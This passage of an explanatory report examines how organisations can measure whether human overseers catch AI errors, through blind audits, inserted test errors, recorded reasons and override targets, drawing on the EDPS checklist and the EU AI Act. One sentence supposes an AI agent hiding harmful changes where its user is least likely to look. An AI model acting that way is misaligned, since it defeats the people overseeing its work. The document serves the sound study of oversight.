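Overseers can game this measure by entering a hasty placeholder, or by guessing what the AI will propose. If a manager sees both answers, overseers also have a reason to stick to the first one, as Almog's freelancers did. An auditor, not the manager, should therefore receive the first answers.

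### A blind check of acceptances

Checking only the overrides shows how many of them were justified, but not how many of the AI's errors the overseer accepted. To estimate that, a reviewer has to re-examine a random sample of accepted cases without knowing what the AI proposed or what the overseer chose.

Suppose doctors override an AI in 49 of 1,000 cases, and later examinations show that the AI was wrong in 30 of the 49. A reviewer then blindly diagnoses 100 of the 951 accepted cases, and the AI turns out to have been wrong in 8 of the 100. If the AI was wrong in the same share of all accepted cases, those cases contain 951 × 0.08, or about 76, errors.

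| | AI wrong | AI right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| Accepted | about 76 | about 875 | 951 |
| Total | about 106 | about 894 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is 30/106, or about 28%, and the false-alarm rate is 19/894, or about 2%. The AI's error rate is 10.6%. A developer who saw only the 4.9% override rate and assumed a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 2% would have estimated the AI's error rate at 5%.

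Eight errors are not many to build an estimate on. With 8 in a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the share of acceptances that contain an error runs from about 3.5% to 15%. This gives the following ranges for the 1,000 cases:

- The AI made between 63 and 174 errors.
- The catch rate was between 17% and 47%.
- The false-alarm rate was between 2.0% and 2.3%.

The false-alarm rate hardly changes because the AI was right in most cases, whatever the sample shows. As a forecast for future cases it is less certain, at roughly 1.3% to 3.3%, because it is based on only 19 mistaken overrides. The catch rate is so uncertain that we can't tell from the audit whether a doctor misses half of the AI's errors or four in five. Checking 400 acceptances and finding 32 errors would narrow the catch rate's range to between 22% and 36%. Even the smaller audit is enough to reject the developer's estimate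 of a 5% error rate for the AI, because the audit's lower limit for that rate is 6.3%.

These ranges account for chance in which cases were chosen, but not for the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose the reviewer detects 90% of the AI's errors in the accepted cases and wrongly reports an error in 3% of the accepted cases the AI got right. The true error rate among acceptances would then be 5.7% instead of 8%, since 0.9 × 5.7% + 0.03 × 94.3% is about 8%, and the estimated catch rate would rise to 35%. A second reviewer helps expose such mistakes. The EDPS describes a version of the "four-eyes principle" in which two people assess a case at the same time, without knowing each other's decision.

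Auditors can make better use of the reviewer's time by having her check doubtful cases more often, as the EDPS also recommends, but they must then weight each group's error rate by the group's size. For example, suppose the AI expressed low confidence in 151 of the accepted cases and high confidence in 800, and the reviewer checked 50 from each group. If she found 7 errors in the low-confidence sample and 1 in the high-confidence sample, the estimate would be 151 × 14% + 800 × 2%, or about 37 errors. An auditor who pooled the samples would again see 8 errors in 100 and estimate 76, about twice as many.

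A blind check is expensive mostly because it takes expert time. It also comes too late for people a wrong decision has already harmed, and the EDPS points out that it does not protect people outside the sample. The easiest way to game it is to let the reviewer see the original decision, which encourages her to confirm it. A department could also steer the sample towards easy cases, or take more care on days when it expects a check. An outsider should therefore draw the sample at random after the decisions are final.

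### Cases with known answers

An organisation can also deliberately insert errors and count how many the overseer catches. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional dangerous items to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and then tells the screener whether she found them.

If an overseer catches 14 of 50 inserted errors, her estimated catch rate is 28%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 42%. This estimate is about as precise as the one from the audit above, but it doesn't need 100 expert diagnoses because whoever prepared the cases already knows the answers. Inserting correct proposals that look suspicious would similarly test for false alarms.

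The result applies only to errors like the inserted ones, as with the software fault in Allegheny County. It provides little evidence about an agent that hides harmful changes where its user is least likely to look.

Inserting errors can also change the behaviour being measured, because an overseer who expects more errors should demand less evidence before overriding. When the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the doctor catches 60% of errors and rejects 2% of correct proposals. Adding 56 errors to her next 1,000 cases would double the error rate to about 10%. If she noticed and adjusted her threshold optimally, she would catch 72% of errors and reject 4% of correct proposals. The test would then overstate the share of errors she catches in ordinary work. Inserting fewer errors would change her behaviour less, but it would take longer to get a precise estimate.

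The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, recommends regularly inserting test cases where this harms neither the operators' performance nor the people whose cases they handle. For example, nobody should send a false risk level into a live VioGén case, but a police force could use old cases in a separate exercise. The test can fail if overseers learn to recognise the inserted cases or warn one another, or if managers choose errors that anyone would notice.

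### Reasons for overriding and for accepting

A reason can show whether an override was about the case, the AI's quality, or the overseer's preferences. The eardrum doctor might write that the patient has a drainage tube that the image doesn't show, that the AI mistook a reflection for fluid, or that she would rather miss a mild infection than treat a healthy child. The first two reasons can be checked afterwards, so they are more useful to the developer than "clinical judgment".

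A form required only for overrides pushes doctors towards accepting, as the twenty-minute form would. A hospital could avoid this by selecting one case in ten at random, before the doctor has chosen, and asking her for a reason whether she accepts or overrides. Overriding would then take no more paperwork than accepting. But at an override rate of 4.9%, the hospital would collect only about five explained overrides per 1,000 cases. It would also collect about 95 explained acceptances, some of which might show that the doctor had doubts.

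People adapt the reasons they give to what the form allows. Ministerio del Interior rules let a police officer raise a VioGén risk level because of signs that the form's indicators don't cover. An officer who thinks the formula gives too little weight to something already on the form can't raise the level for that reason. She may keep the level or find another reason to raise it, and either way the developers wouldn't learn her actual objection. Overseers can also paste in the same acceptable sentence every time.

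Recorded reasons matter most when the overseer's aims differ from those the observer assumes. The EDPS describes experiments in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals to make hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias and others from one that was not. The participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An observer could not have told from their override rates which AI was biased, but would have understood why if participants had honestly recorded that they chose what suited the company better.

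### Who should see an individual's override rate

If overseers know that their manager can't see how often they override, they have less reason to use overrides to look skilled. A company can measure this effect by repeating Almog's comparison, promising a random half of its overseers that managers will see only their results and then comparing the two groups' override rates.

If individual rates are hidden, a manager can't identify the person who approves everything without looking. One solution is for an independent auditor to keep the names and tell the manager only when someone needs training. The auditor should be slow to do so, because most individual records are too short to support a judgment about skill. If one doctor's cases include ten errors by the AI and she catches three, her catch rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 65%.

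Fear of consequences can also suppress justified overrides. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system in case its recommendation turns out to be correct. Under the EDPS checklist, operators should be able to halt a whole system without risk of reprisal, and failures should lead to a search for causes rather than scapegoats. The checklist also includes audit trails, so that someone remains accountable. An organisation can meet both aims if it keeps a full record and restricts who can read it.

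The restriction is easy to undermine. In a team of three, a manager can often work out who was on duty, and after a serious failure there will be pressure to open the files.

### Why a target destroys the meaning of an override rate

A minimum override rate, which some organisations may be tempted to set to prove that people are in control, can lead people to reject correct proposals. Suppose the hospital in the audit requires its doctors to override at least 10% of proposals, which means 51 more overrides per 1,000 cases. The doctors had already overridden the proposals they most doubted, so suppose they choose the additional ones at random from those they would have accepted. About 4 of these 51 proposals will be wrong and 47 will be correct.

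| | No target | Target of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides per 1,000 cases | 49 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 28% | 32% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 7% |
| Overrides in which the AI was wrong | 61% | 34% |
| Likelihood ratio of an override for an AI error | 13 | 4 |

Each override is now much weaker evidence that the AI was wrong, and the override rate is no longer evidence of the AI's quality at all. If an update halved the number of errors, the doctors would still override 100 proposals because the hospital requires it, so a 10% rate is equally probable with a good AI and a poor one. The rate also can't be used to distinguish a careful doctor from a careless one, since both will meet the target.

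A maximum number of overrides causes a similar problem. If the hospital allowed only 20 overrides per 1,000 cases, doctors might save them for the clearest errors. Each override would then be reliable, but even if all 20 were justified, the catch rate would fall to 19%. The developer would see fewer overrides even though the AI had not improved.

An unofficial limit on overrides can arise even if nobody sets a number. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and advisers had the authority to change its classification. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Where a manager had prohibited changes, an adviser's acceptance gave no information about whether she agreed with the algorithm.

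The EDPS checklist suggests override frequency as one possible performance indicator. This is harmless as a description, and a sudden change may be worth investigating. But the checklist also states that a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly isn't ready for use. Although reasonable, this advice gives a department that wants to keep its system a reason to keep overrides rare.

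The checklist's other example of an indicator, the error detection rate, is closer to what an observer needs. However, an overseer can meet any target for it by rejecting every proposal. An organisation that rewards a high detection rate therefore has to penalise false alarms as well, and it has to estimate the rates of detection and false alarms from cases that the overseers didn't select.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act would add

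Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* explains that this oversight is meant to reduce risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the Act expects overseers to be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its outputs, stay alert to relying on it too much, and intervene or reverse, override or disregard its outputs.

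An override record can be interpreted only if the overseer is able to reject proposals and tell good ones from bad ones. If the overseer lacks either ability, their acceptance of a proposal reveals nothing about it.

But a hospital could give its doctors all of these abilities and still have a log that can be explained in several ways. Suppose it trains them to interpret the classifier, warns them about overreliance and puts a large override button on the screen. If they then accept 95% of its classifications, the hospital won't know whether the classifier is excellent or the doctors have stopped checking. None of these abilities involves recording a doctor's first opinion or re-examining the cases she accepted.

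The EDPS checklist goes further, although it is voluntary and, according to the EDPS, not a tool for assessing legal compliance. It asks institutions to record and analyse every override, and to audit a defined share of decision logs, such as 10%. For 1,000 decisions, a random 10% would include about 95 acceptances, nearly as many as in the worked audit. The checklist also calls for the sample to contain different kinds of outcome, but it doesn't require the reviewer to be unaware of the original decision. An institution could easily add this by hiding two columns of the log from the reviewer until she has given her own answer.
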